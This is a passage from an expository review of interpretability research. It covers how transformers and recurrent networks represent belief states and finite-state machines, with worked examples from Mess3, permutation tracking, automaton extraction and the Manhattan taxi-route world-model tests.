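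This is stronger evidence than a probe for labels would give. To classify an Othello square, a probe only has to separate three groups of activations, and many different arrangements would allow that. The map for Mess3 has 195 adjustable numbers but must place tens of thousands of sequences correctly, including their distances from one another. The formula for beliefs also left researchers no comparable choice of target, whereas the Othello probes improved greatly once researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

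Mess3 has a serious weakness as a test, however, because a network that represented only its own next-symbol probabilities would pass. The probability of each next symbol is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the corresponding state, so the beliefs and the correct predictions form fractals that differ only in scale.

### Different beliefs, same next symbol

Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. An observer has to work out where each group of three begins and what it contains, and can hold 36 different beliefs while doing so.

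Many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit. Suppose the observer knows that a new group has just started. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is, but the third will equal the second if the first was 0 and be its opposite if the first was 1. A recurrent network that represented these two cases the same way would lose information it needed one step later. A transformer could do so and still predict perfectly, because attention can look back at the first bit. Only an experiment can show whether a transformer represents them differently.

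The trained transformer did represent them differently. Distances between its representations of different beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-bit probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers found it only by giving the linear map the activations of all the layers together, which also gave the map more inputs to fit with. They expected the final layer to lose the distinctions, since it only has to produce the next prediction.

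These results don't show that the network uses the beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* by editing the original Mess3 network's activations just before the output. They first used an ordinary linear probe like the one that had revealed the fractal. The probe decoded beliefs almost perfectly, but edits along its directions had almost no effect on the predictions.

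The formula for the probe's weights explains how this can happen. Suppose v is one of the directions along which the activations vary independently. The weight that the probe gives to v is

w = cov(v, belief) / (var(v) + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. If the activations hardly vary along v, the denominator is tiny, so even a trace of correlation with the belief produces an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held over 90% of the probe's squared weight.

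With λ = 0.1, the probe's error in decoding beliefs was about 40 times larger, but edits along its directions mostly changed the predictions as intended, and the error after editing fell from 0.214 to 0.002. The fractal the probe produced was visibly distorted. This is unsurprising because the output layer exponentiates its inputs to compute probabilities, so the directions it uses should encode log probabilities rather than probabilities.

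So the network does use something close to the belief. But these edits came after all the layers that could have updated it, and in Mess3 the belief is equivalent to the next-token prediction. The result shows which directions the output depends on, but not how the network updates its belief.

### How attention replaces a chain of updates with a sum

The exact formula computes each belief from the one before it. As with the Othello boards, a transformer has too few layers to follow a long chain of these updates step by step. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out what one layer of attention could do instead, then looked for it in single-layer transformers trained on different versions of Mess3 (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025).

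An attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors, one from each position so far. It can therefore add up a separate correction for each symbol:

belief ≈ π + Σₛ [Pr(state now | symbol at step s) − π].

Here π is the belief before any symbols arrive. Each correction is the change that one symbol would make if it were the only evidence. Older symbols have smaller corrections because the state may have changed since. For the two coins, the correction is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with each step. A head raises the probability of A by 0.182 when it has just been tossed and by 0.145 one toss later. The table compares the sum with the exact belief.

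| Tosses | Exact probability of A | Sum of separate corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| heads | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| heads, heads | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| heads, tails | 0.404 | 0.423 |
| tails, heads | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| heads, heads, heads, heads | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The sum works well when the evidence is mixed. When heads repeat, it overestimates the probability of A because it counts each head as if it were the only evidence for A. After four heads, the estimate is above 1.

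The trained transformers behaved much as this account predicts. In Mess3, the corrections should shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The attention weights fell at about this rate and depended very little on which symbols had appeared. Immediately after attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum instead of the exact beliefs. A small network that processes each position separately then transformed this fractal into the fractal of exact beliefs. The match with the sum was best when states emitted their own symbol with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range. The original Mess3 experiment used 0.85 and a deeper network, so the explanation may hold less exactly there.

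One prediction was that a single attention head can't produce the corrections when x is above 1/3, because attention weights can't be negative. For these values of x, the process is more likely to move to any given other state in one step than to stay where it is, so 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. As expected, single-head transformers performed worse on these processes. Two-head transformers learned the predicted solution, in which the heads attend to alternate steps and add vectors pointing in opposite directions.

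These networks recompute each belief from the whole sequence, giving less weight to older observations, instead of applying the transition rule to an earlier belief. They have still learned something about the rule, since the rate at which their attention fades depends on how often the hidden state changes. A single-layer transformer has to recompute each belief because later positions can't access the belief computed at an earlier one. A deeper network could carry a belief forward, but the 2024 study of Mess3 did not test for a mechanism that does so.

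### Several hidden processes at once

The number of possible hidden states grows exponentially with the number of parts in a process. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so specifying an arbitrary probability distribution over them takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1. If the processes are independent, the probability of each joint state is the product of five separate probabilities, so two numbers per process are enough, or ten in all.

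Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns joint beliefs about several processes or separate beliefs about each one in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They combined the outputs of five processes into one of 432 symbols, so that nothing in the data indicated that there were five. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas the full joint beliefs would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the others.

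They then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, and representing them separately loses information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations expanded into more dimensions only later, and expanded further when there was more noise. The researchers conclude that transformers tend to represent the world in parts, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

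The output may explain some of this preference. When the processes are independent, the logarithm of a symbol's probability is the sum of five terms, one from each process, and an output layer can easily compute this sum from separate representations. These processes also have the same weakness as Mess3, because the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the prediction for that process.

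Beliefs about two processes can stay separate even when the processes influence each other. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, proved this for two processes that each receive the other's output, provided that they start out independent and the observer sees both outputs. The observer can then use those outputs to update each belief without using the other belief. In transformers trained on such a pair, the researchers replaced the belief about one process with the corresponding belief from another sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited predictions and the ideal predictions for the new combination of beliefs. The edits failed for some of the processes they tried.

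Hiding one process's outputs makes the problem harder, although the data become simpler. The observer has to consider what the hidden outputs might have been, which makes its beliefs about the two processes depend on each other. In one set of examples, the ideal beliefs went from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the transformers' activations went from an average of 16 dimensions to 27.

### A walk with a deadline

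The same approach works for processes without hidden states. It applies to predictive vectors in general, which are lists of numbers containing all the information the past gives about the future. For a hidden Markov model, the vector can be the belief, and for other processes it may be something like a position and a time.

In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a walker on a square grid makes 20 random moves and must finish where it started. All the paths that do so are equally likely. The best prediction depends only on where the walker is and how many moves remain. With u = x + y, v = x − y and τ moves left, the probability of a move that changes u by Δu and v by Δv (each +1 or −1) is

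¼ (1 − uΔu/τ)(1 − vΔv/τ).

If the walker is two squares to the right of the start with 12 moves left, it goes left with probability 0.34, right with 0.17, and up or down with 0.24 each. From a given square, the walker is more likely to step towards the start when fewer moves remain.

The researchers trained small transformers on the first eight moves of such walks and compared the activations with two predictive vectors derived by hand. One contains only the information needed to predict the next move. The other, which is enough to predict all future moves, consists of x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of moves so far. They found the fuller vector immediately after the first attention layer and the next-move vector near the output.

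They also fitted the map in reverse, predicting the activations from the vector. An ordinary probe can succeed even if the quantity accounts for a tiny part of the activations, as the Mess3 edits showed, but the reverse map fails in that case. Here, just three numbers explained between 86% and 99% of the variation in the activations after attention.

In one version of the grid, obstacles left three different positions with identical probabilities for the next move, but the trained transformers still represented the positions differently. The attention head gives nearly equal weight to all the moves so far, and the average of the moves is the walker's displacement divided by t. As with the fresh count described earlier, the position therefore takes almost no extra computation, whether or not the next prediction needs it. This is a simpler explanation for the different representations than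 planning for later predictions.

The researchers also trained recurrent networks, which predicted the walks equally well. Linear probes could read the position and time from these networks too, but the two quantities explained much less of the activations and did not appear at a separate stage. The theory of optimal prediction specifies the information that both kinds of network need, but not how either one arranges or computes it. For example, Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that someone had built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

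### Sequences that the theory does not cover

The theory also covers only sequences that the process can produce. In the three-bit process, suppose the observer knows where a group starts and sees 0, then 1. The third bit must be 1. If a 0 arrives instead, every entry of ηT⁽ˣ⁾ is zero, and the update divides zero by zero. The network will still produce a prediction, but optimality on the training data does not determine what that prediction should be. This problem does not arise in Mess3, where every sequence is possible. The grid study did not test its networks on unfamiliar data.

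Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed themselves. The language models had learned from ordinary text, so they had to infer each unfamiliar process from the prompt. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, the largest model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

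Linear probes nevertheless decoded the ideal beliefs well, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations gave a better estimate of the belief than the true next-letter probabilities could, so the models represented more than their next prediction. Replacing the beliefs at the last ten positions moved the predictions towards those the new beliefs implied, while inserting random beliefs did not.

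These edits changed the next-letter probabilities along with the rest of the belief, so either could have caused the effect. Further edits therefore changed only the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next-letter probabilities. A language model that updated its beliefs would have to use this part when the next letter arrived. Later layers carried the change forward, but whether it affects predictions for subsequent letters is unresolved.

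## Finite-state machines inside transformers and recurrent networks

A finite-state machine is a process with a finite set of states and a deterministic transition rule. The rule fits in a table with one row per state and one column per input, so researchers can check a network against it entry by entry. Belief states also update deterministically, but there are usually infinitely many of them, so a table can't list them all. The walker on a walled line, where a move into a wall has no effect, is a finite-state machine with ten table entries.

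| Position | After L | After R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

An automaton adds an output to each state of such a machine. Often the output is "accept" or "reject", and the automaton accepts a string of inputs if it finishes in an accepting state. If position 5 is the only accepting state, the walker's automaton accepts R R R R and rejects R R R L.

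### One update function or a fixed stack of layers

A recurrent network has the same form as a finite-state machine. It computes h(t) = g(h(t−1), x(t)), with the same weights in g at every step. If g reproduces the machine's transition table exactly, the network can track the machine's state for as long as the input continues.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. As with the Othello boards, there are usually too few layers to apply the transition table once for every input. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can avoid this problem with shortcuts that combine moves before the state is available.

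On the walled line, the move R corresponds to the list (2, 3, 4, 5, 5), which gives the new position for each of the five old ones. L corresponds to (1, 1, 2, 3, 4). Following each position through both lists gives (1, 2, 3, 4, 4) for R then L, which is correct wherever the walker starts. A transformer can therefore combine neighbouring moves in one layer, neighbouring pairs in the next, and so on, doubling the number of moves covered each time. This takes more width than storing a single state, because the network has to store an entry for every possible state.

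For some machines, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length of the sequence. One example is a machine that tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. A single layer can count the 1s using attention and then compute whether the count is even. But the machine has only two states and keeps no count, so the network has to learn separately which counts are even. Liu and colleagues found that their transformers' accuracy fell on sequences with an unusual number of 1s, while an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate.

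In one study, researchers trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 finite-state machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. However, training was unstable, and the more complicated machines needed deeper networks.

The theory also identifies machines for which the number of layers must grow with the length of the sequence, unless two classes of circuits that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The smallest such machine has 60 states, which correspond to half the possible rearrangements of five objects.

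### Tracking five objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how trained transformers keep track of the order of five objects. The input is a list of rearrangements, and after each one the network must give the current order, which is one of 5! = 120 possibilities. Barrington showed in 1986 that many other problems can be put in this form, including the simulation of any finite-state machine.

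Most of the experiments used a Pythia language model with 160 million parameters, already trained to predict ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned it on sequences of 100 rearrangements, and did the same with three objects, which have only six possible orders. They trained the network to output the state, so the state can be decoded near the output, as expected, but the experiments also provide evidence about how the network computes it.

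### Composing neighbours, then pairs, then fours

Suppose the objects A, B and C start in that order. Let 213 mean that the object in position 1 moves to position 2, the one in position 2 moves to position 1, and the one in position 3 stays. The four moves 213, 132, 321 and 231 then give these orders:

ABC → BAC → BCA → ACB → BAC

This calculation takes four sequential steps, while the associative algorithm takes two. It works because grouping doesn't change a product of rearrangements, so a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄), where the leftmost move comes first.

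To combine 213 with 132, we follow each position through both moves. Position 1 goes to 2 and then to 3. Position 2 goes to 1 and stays there, and position 3 stays and then goes to 2. The result is 312. In the same way, 321 and 231 combine to give 132. In the second step, 312 and 132 combine to give 213, which turns ABC into BAC, as before.

A transformer performs these calculations at every item in parallel. The table shows what the vector at each move would contain.

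| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 213 | 132 | 321 | 231 |
| After layer 1 | 213 | 312 | 312 | 132 |
| After layer 2 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 213 |

After layer l, the vector at each move contains the combined effect of the last 2ˡ moves, or of all the moves so far if there are fewer. Six layers cover 64 moves and seven cover 128, so a sequence of 100 moves needs seven layers.

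The intermediate results often combine only some of the moves so far, so they are not states. After layer 1, the vector at move 3 contains 312, the combined effect of moves 2 and 3, but the rearrangement from ABC to the true order at that point is 132. A probe for the current state would fail there, even though later layers go on to compute it correctly.

When moves are rearrangements, combining two blocks of moves is the same operation as applying a move to a state. A layer that combines every pair of blocks correctly therefore contains the whole transition table. But the network applies this table to blocks of moves, not to the state it has just output. Layers also don't share weights, so each one has to learn its own copy of the table.

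Overwriting the state and supplying another move would therefore give mixed results. Suppose we overwrite the 312 at move 2, after layer 1, with 123, the permutation that leaves everything in place. The answer at move 4 becomes 132, which is what moves 3 and 4 would do to ABC. The answer at move 3 doesn't change, because the network computes it from move 1 and the combined effect of moves 2 and 3. The edit would therefore suggest a running state if we checked move 4, and a fresh calculation if we checked move 3.

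### Finding the parity first

Li and colleagues found that some networks use a different method, which begins with parity. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of a sequence depends only on how many odd moves it contains. In the example, 213, 132 and 321 are single swaps and 231 takes two. The total is five, so the result must be one of the odd arrangements, which are 213, 132 and 321.

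Parity reduces the 120 candidate orderings of five objects to 60. A network can compute parity in a few layers however long the sequence is, since it only has to count the odd moves and check whether the count is even. A further computation selects one of the 60 remaining candidates by combining neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on.

With three objects, the two parts were visible in the activations. The six orders formed the corners of a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other. Each long edge joined an even order to an odd one, and the pairings differed between networks. If 123 is paired with 213, for instance, "odd" and that edge together identify 213. With five objects, the arrangement was less tidy. The two parities were still symmetrical, but the remaining clusters mainly reflected the position of the first object.

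The parity-first networks also had attention heads that concentrated on odd moves. In one network for three objects, the clearest of these heads gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In an associative network on the same task, no head did this at more than about 3% of the lengths.

### How patching and probing separate the two

To identify the algorithm, Li and colleagues ran each network on two sequences that differed only in the first move and so always ended in different orders. They then reran the second sequence, but at one layer they replaced the activations from the beginning up to a chosen move with those from the first sequence. They measured how far this restored the first sequence's answer.

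In the associative algorithm, information about the first move spreads over twice as many positions with each layer. The replacement must therefore cover about the first 8 moves after layer 3 and about the first 64 after layer 6. A network that applied one move per layer would pass this information along by only one position per layer. The researchers found no network with that pattern, and none that computed the complete answer in a fixed number of layers, although a fixed number is enough in theory for three objects.

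In a parity-first network, after an early layer the vector at the last move already contains the parity, so changing earlier vectors can no longer correct it. If the two sequences have the same parity, the pattern is the same as for the associative algorithm. If their parities differ, the replacement restores the rest of the answer but leaves the parity wrong. Averaging over both kinds of pairs therefore gives a middle region where the answer is only partly restored.

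Linear probes led to the same classification. In both kinds of network, the accuracy of a probe for the state rose roughly exponentially with depth. A probe for parity reached perfect accuracy in the early layers of parity-first networks, but in associative networks it either never succeeded or succeeded only at the last layer.

Li and colleagues point out that these patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a network uses it. Another algorithm could move information between positions at the same rate. The experiments provide stronger evidence against step-by-step updating than for any specific alternative. This is especially true for parity-first networks, where the researchers leave open how the network computes the part of the answer that parity doesn't determine.

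### Which algorithm generalises, and what leads to it

The associative networks generally remained accurate on longer sequences than the parity-first ones did. In both kinds, accuracy was almost perfect up to some length and then dropped steeply. In an associative network, accuracy on the state and on its parity dropped at the same length. A parity-first network still gave the correct parity on sequences too long for it to find the state, which suggests that its second computation is the weak part.

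The difference appeared early in training. Parity-first networks learned to give the right parity over all 100 moves before they learned the states, whereas associative networks improved at both together. The associative networks also tended to learn faster and reach a lower final error.

Architecture and initial weights affected which algorithm a network learned more than its size did. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-first algorithm if they started from random weights. Even the order of the training examples could determine the algorithm.

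Li and colleagues could also control which algorithm the networks learned, at least for three objects. Networks first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-first algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. To produce the associative algorithm, they started with randomly initialised networks and first trained them to predict the next symbol in artificial documents. The symbols were the six rearrangements, and each document mixed a few topics that favoured different symbols. The same training on uniformly random symbols had no effect.

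The parity result is easy to explain, because the network starts with a useful partial answer and builds on it. It isn't clear why the artificial documents help, since predicting their symbols doesn't require composing any rearrangements. Of five GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer sequences, two became associative and three became parity-first, although this training might have been expected to favour the associative algorithm because parity should be less useful on short sequences.

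### Writing each state down

A transformer can get around the limit set by its depth by writing down each intermediate state. The written state becomes part of the input to the next pass through the layers, so a transformer that writes out 100 states can apply the transition table 100 times. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write out the states of three machines, each with 60 states and 60 possible moves. The states of one machine were the even permutations of five objects, which are half of all their rearrangements.

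The network needs only the last written state and the current move to write the next state, so the rule is a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. Patching experiments suggested that, to look up an entry, attention heads copy the current move to the position of the last written state, and the late feedforward layers, which process each position separately, then produce the next state. The last of these layers contributed about 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

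For each state, exactly 60 of the 3,600 pairs of state and move lead to it. Zhang and colleagues could match 90% of the last feedforward layer's neurons to a particular resulting state, and about 15.5% of the neurons responded to exactly the right 60 pairs. They also compared the sets of active neurons, N₁ and N₂, for two prompts:

overlap = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|

The overlap was close to 1 when two prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. The researchers conclude that the network contains the automaton. However, that state is also the next word the network has to produce, so the neurons are weaker evidence that the network represents the state separately from its output.

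The researchers learned more about the transition rule by putting errors into the written states. If any state except the last was false, the network still predicted the next one almost perfectly, so it doesn't recompute the answer from the whole written record. If the last state was false, accuracy fell to 1.7%, which shows that the network depends on that state. It doesn't show whether the network applies the rule to that state. A network that correctly applied the move to the false state would score 0%, because a rearrangement never takes two different orders to the same one, while random guessing among the 60 states would score about 1.7%. Counting how often the network's answer is the correct successor of the false state would be more informative.

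Training on examples with false last states raised the accuracy to 89.6%. Probes could then decode the true previous state from the network's activations even though the text contained a false one. The network must therefore get the state from somewhere other than the last written word, probably from its activations at an earlier position.

Another experiment tested whether the network had learned the table or only familiar sequences. Each training sequence used moves from one group, such as a particular type of rearrangement, while the test sequences mixed the groups. The transformer generalised perfectly to the mixed sequences, but the LSTM did not. The transformer's result is what we would expect from a network that looks up one transition at a time, because the training data contained every transition and only the combinations were new.

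Longer sequences produced the opposite result. After training on sequences of up to 20 moves, the transformer was 99% accurate at 20 moves, 87% at 22, 9% at 25 and 0% at 30, while the LSTM remained perfect. The transition table is the same at every length, so the problem may be in finding the right move to apply. If so, a network can have an accurate table and still fail to work as a finite-state machine because it looks up the wrong move.

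### Turning hidden vectors into a table

Extracting a finite-state machine is easier from a recurrent network than from a transformer, because all the information a recurrent network retains about the past is in one vector. But the vector's entries are real numbers, so it can take infinitely many values, and researchers have to decide which values count as the same state.

In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the vector into equal intervals and treated each resulting cell as a state. They took one vector from each cell, supplied every possible input, and recorded which cell came next. This fills in a transition table, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the vector. Even with only two intervals per number, a vector of 50 numbers has 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Other researchers grouped the vectors the network produced into a chosen number of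 clusters. If that number is too small, a cluster can merge states with different futures, such as positions 3 and 4 on the walker's line.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, let the network's behaviour determine how many states are necessary. They worked with networks that classify strings as belonging to a language or not, and used an algorithm called L*, which Angluin had introduced in 1987. L* builds an automaton by asking two kinds of question:

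1. Does the network accept this string? The researchers answer by running the network.
2. Is this automaton equivalent to the network? If not, L* needs a counterexample, which is a string that the two classify differently.

L* separates states by what can follow them. For example, "(" and "((" are both unbalanced, but adding ")" balances only the first, so the two strings must lead to different states.

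The second question is much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues built another automaton by grouping the network's hidden vectors, starting with every vector in one group. They explored this automaton and the one from L* in parallel, and when the two disagreed, they ran the relevant strings through the network. If L*'s automaton was wrong, L* received a counterexample and revised it. If the grouping was wrong, they split one group in two and started again.

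The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven small, common test languages in under two seconds. The researchers also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and for 36 of them the extraction finished and returned exactly the automaton that defined the training data. By contrast, dividing the range of each hidden number in two often produced tables with over 60,000 states that were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

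The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, extraction showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The researchers could not extract a useful automaton from this network. The 134-state automaton that L* proposed after about three minutes was barely better than chance on the training strings.

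No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth of nesting, because it would need a different state for each number of open parentheses. The extracted automata were correct up to a depth of 8, and each new counterexample typically added one level. The extraction also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that the final automaton is equivalent to the network. The two automata might agree with each other but differ from the network on a string the search never reached. But every counterexample the method finds is genuine, because the researchers check it on the network.

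### From a network to a Python program

A transition table can be correct but hard to understand. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) converted recurrent networks into short Python programs using MIPS, an automatic method with four stages.

1. Train a recurrent network, searching for the smallest one that performs the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs.
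3. Find discrete variables in its hidden vectors, which gives a transition table.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the table, and insert them into a Python loop.

The second stage is possible because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Suppose the update is h(t) = Wh(t−1) + Vx(t). We can replace every hidden vector h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, as long as we also replace W with AWA⁻¹ and V with AV, and multiply the output weights by A⁻¹. MIPS chooses A so that the hidden numbers interact as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

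The third stage looks for either bits or whole numbers. Four tight clusters of hidden vectors may represent two bits, while a regular lattice may represent whole numbers. For example, if a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can write the values as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and use k as the variable.

One network learned to add two binary numbers, receiving one pair of digits at each step, from right to left. Its hidden vectors formed four clusters, which MIPS mapped to two bits, one for the digit to write and one for the carry. From these bits, MIPS recovered the binary version of the addition method that children learn.

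| Carry plus the two new digits | Digit to write | New carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program first adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carry, writes 0 and carries 1 again. Finally it writes the remaining 1, which gives 100, or 4.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and obtained a correct program for 32. They had already discarded every task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so the success rate of about 52% applies only to networks that had solved their tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, wrote correct programs for 30 of the tasks from input-output examples, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

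MIPS assumes that a network has discrete states and that its hidden vectors represent them with little noise. In some networks, the vectors were too noisy, so the table contained a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted it. Other networks used continuous quantities, for example to track which digit had appeared most often, and had no discrete states to find. MIPS also failed on some tasks very similar to ones it solved. For example, it recovered a program for adding numbers modulo 3, but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

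The networks were also very small. Sixteen of the tasks needed only one hidden number, and the largest network had 81. Michaud and colleagues listed transformers as a direction for future work. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites their study, applies program synthesis to attention.

### What a full extraction adds to a probe

A probe on the adding network could decode the carry perfectly, but it would not show how the carry changes. The extracted rule gives the next carry for all eight combinations of the two carry values and four digit pairs. Each step of a longer calculation is one of these cases, so if all eight are correct, the rule works for sequences of any length, including those that researchers would not have tried when testing a probe.

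Researchers can also run an extracted rule from states that never appeared in the data, or compare it exactly with the true machine. To compare two automata, they start both in their initial states, give both every possible input, and record each pair of states the automata reach together. The number of pairs is finite, so the comparison always finishes. The automata are equivalent if their outputs match in every recorded pair.

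Michaud and colleagues translated the adding program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that code is correct. They then formally proved that the program correctly adds any two ten-digit binary numbers, a total of over a million pairs.

The proof applies directly only to the program, not the network. MIPS counts a task as solved when the program performs it correctly, even if the program doesn't reproduce the network's behaviour on every input. To extend the proof to the network, researchers would have to show that the network's update takes every reachable vector in one cluster to the correct next cluster, including vectors outside the sample. Without such a proof, small errors could build up over a long sequence until a vector leaves its cluster and the network stops following the program.

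## The street map inside a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes

A street map is a finite-state machine in which intersections are the states and turns are the transitions between them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the turns of routes through Manhattan. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, but they concluded from the outputs that the networks were far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in the preprint *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of one of the same networks and reported that it contains an accurate map. Both groups accept that the network makes mistakes, but they explain them differently.

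### Routes as lists of turns

Vafa and colleagues took records of taxi rides from early 2014 and matched each pickup and dropoff to the nearest intersection. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each street is labeled with one of eight compass directions. No two streets leave the same intersection in the same direction, so the current intersection and a direction determine the next one.

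A training example consists of the origin, the destination, a list of directions such as N, NW or E, and a symbol for the end of the ride. The network never receives the intersections along the way, so it has to infer them from the directions. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because a ride may end only at its destination.

The researchers made three training sets from this map:

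- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the two ends of a real taxi ride.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes, computed after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take random streets for up to 100 moves.

They trained a 12-layer transformer on the first set and 48-layer transformers on the other two. All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of the complete routes they generated for new pairs of origin and destination were valid. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

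### Same state, same continuations

Different intersections can permit the same next moves, as positions 3 and 4 do on the walker's original line, and then only a longer continuation distinguishes them. R R, for example, is legal from 3 but not from 4. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that such a continuation exists for any two distinct states of a minimal automaton, which is one with no redundant states. Conversely, sequences that lead to the same state have the same legal continuations. R R L L and R L R L, for example, both bring the walker back to 1, so the same moves are legal after either.

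Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The compression test compares two routes of equal length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. They sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route, allowing only turns with a probability above 0.01. The pair passes if every turn in all 30 still has a probability above 0.01 when the continuations follow the second route instead. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

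The distinction test takes two routes that end in different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first route but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after the first route but not the second. Precision starts from the continuations that the network accepts after only the first route, and is the share of them that are legal on the map after only that route.

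| Training routes | Intersection decoded by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A network with the true map would score 1 on all three tests. The random-walk network scores close to 1 on distinction but fails half of the compression pairs. When the researchers compared only the next turn after each pair of routes, the network passed every time, so the disagreements appear later in the continuations.

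The compression test is strict. With continuations of about 80 turns each, a pair has to pass about 2,400 checks, so a network would fail half its pairs if only one turn in about 3,500 fell below the threshold. No threshold gave good scores on every measure. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the random-walk network's compression score from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller run. At one in a million the score was 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network accepted many illegal turns.

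However, the Othello network trained on random games passed, scoring 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

### A map drawn from the outputs

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from each network's outputs. They had each network generate routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and followed the turns on the true map. Where a turn had no matching street, their algorithm added one, choosing the endpoint that let the route continue as long as possible. The algorithm limited the length of each added street and the number of streets leaving an intersection. For the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over the surrounding blocks.

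A few random errors could also produce false streets, so the researchers corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. The network's errors therefore don't resemble random ones, but they could still be errors about position rather than streets. If the network loses track of its position, its next turns will fit some other part of the city, and the algorithm will have to draw a street that leads there.

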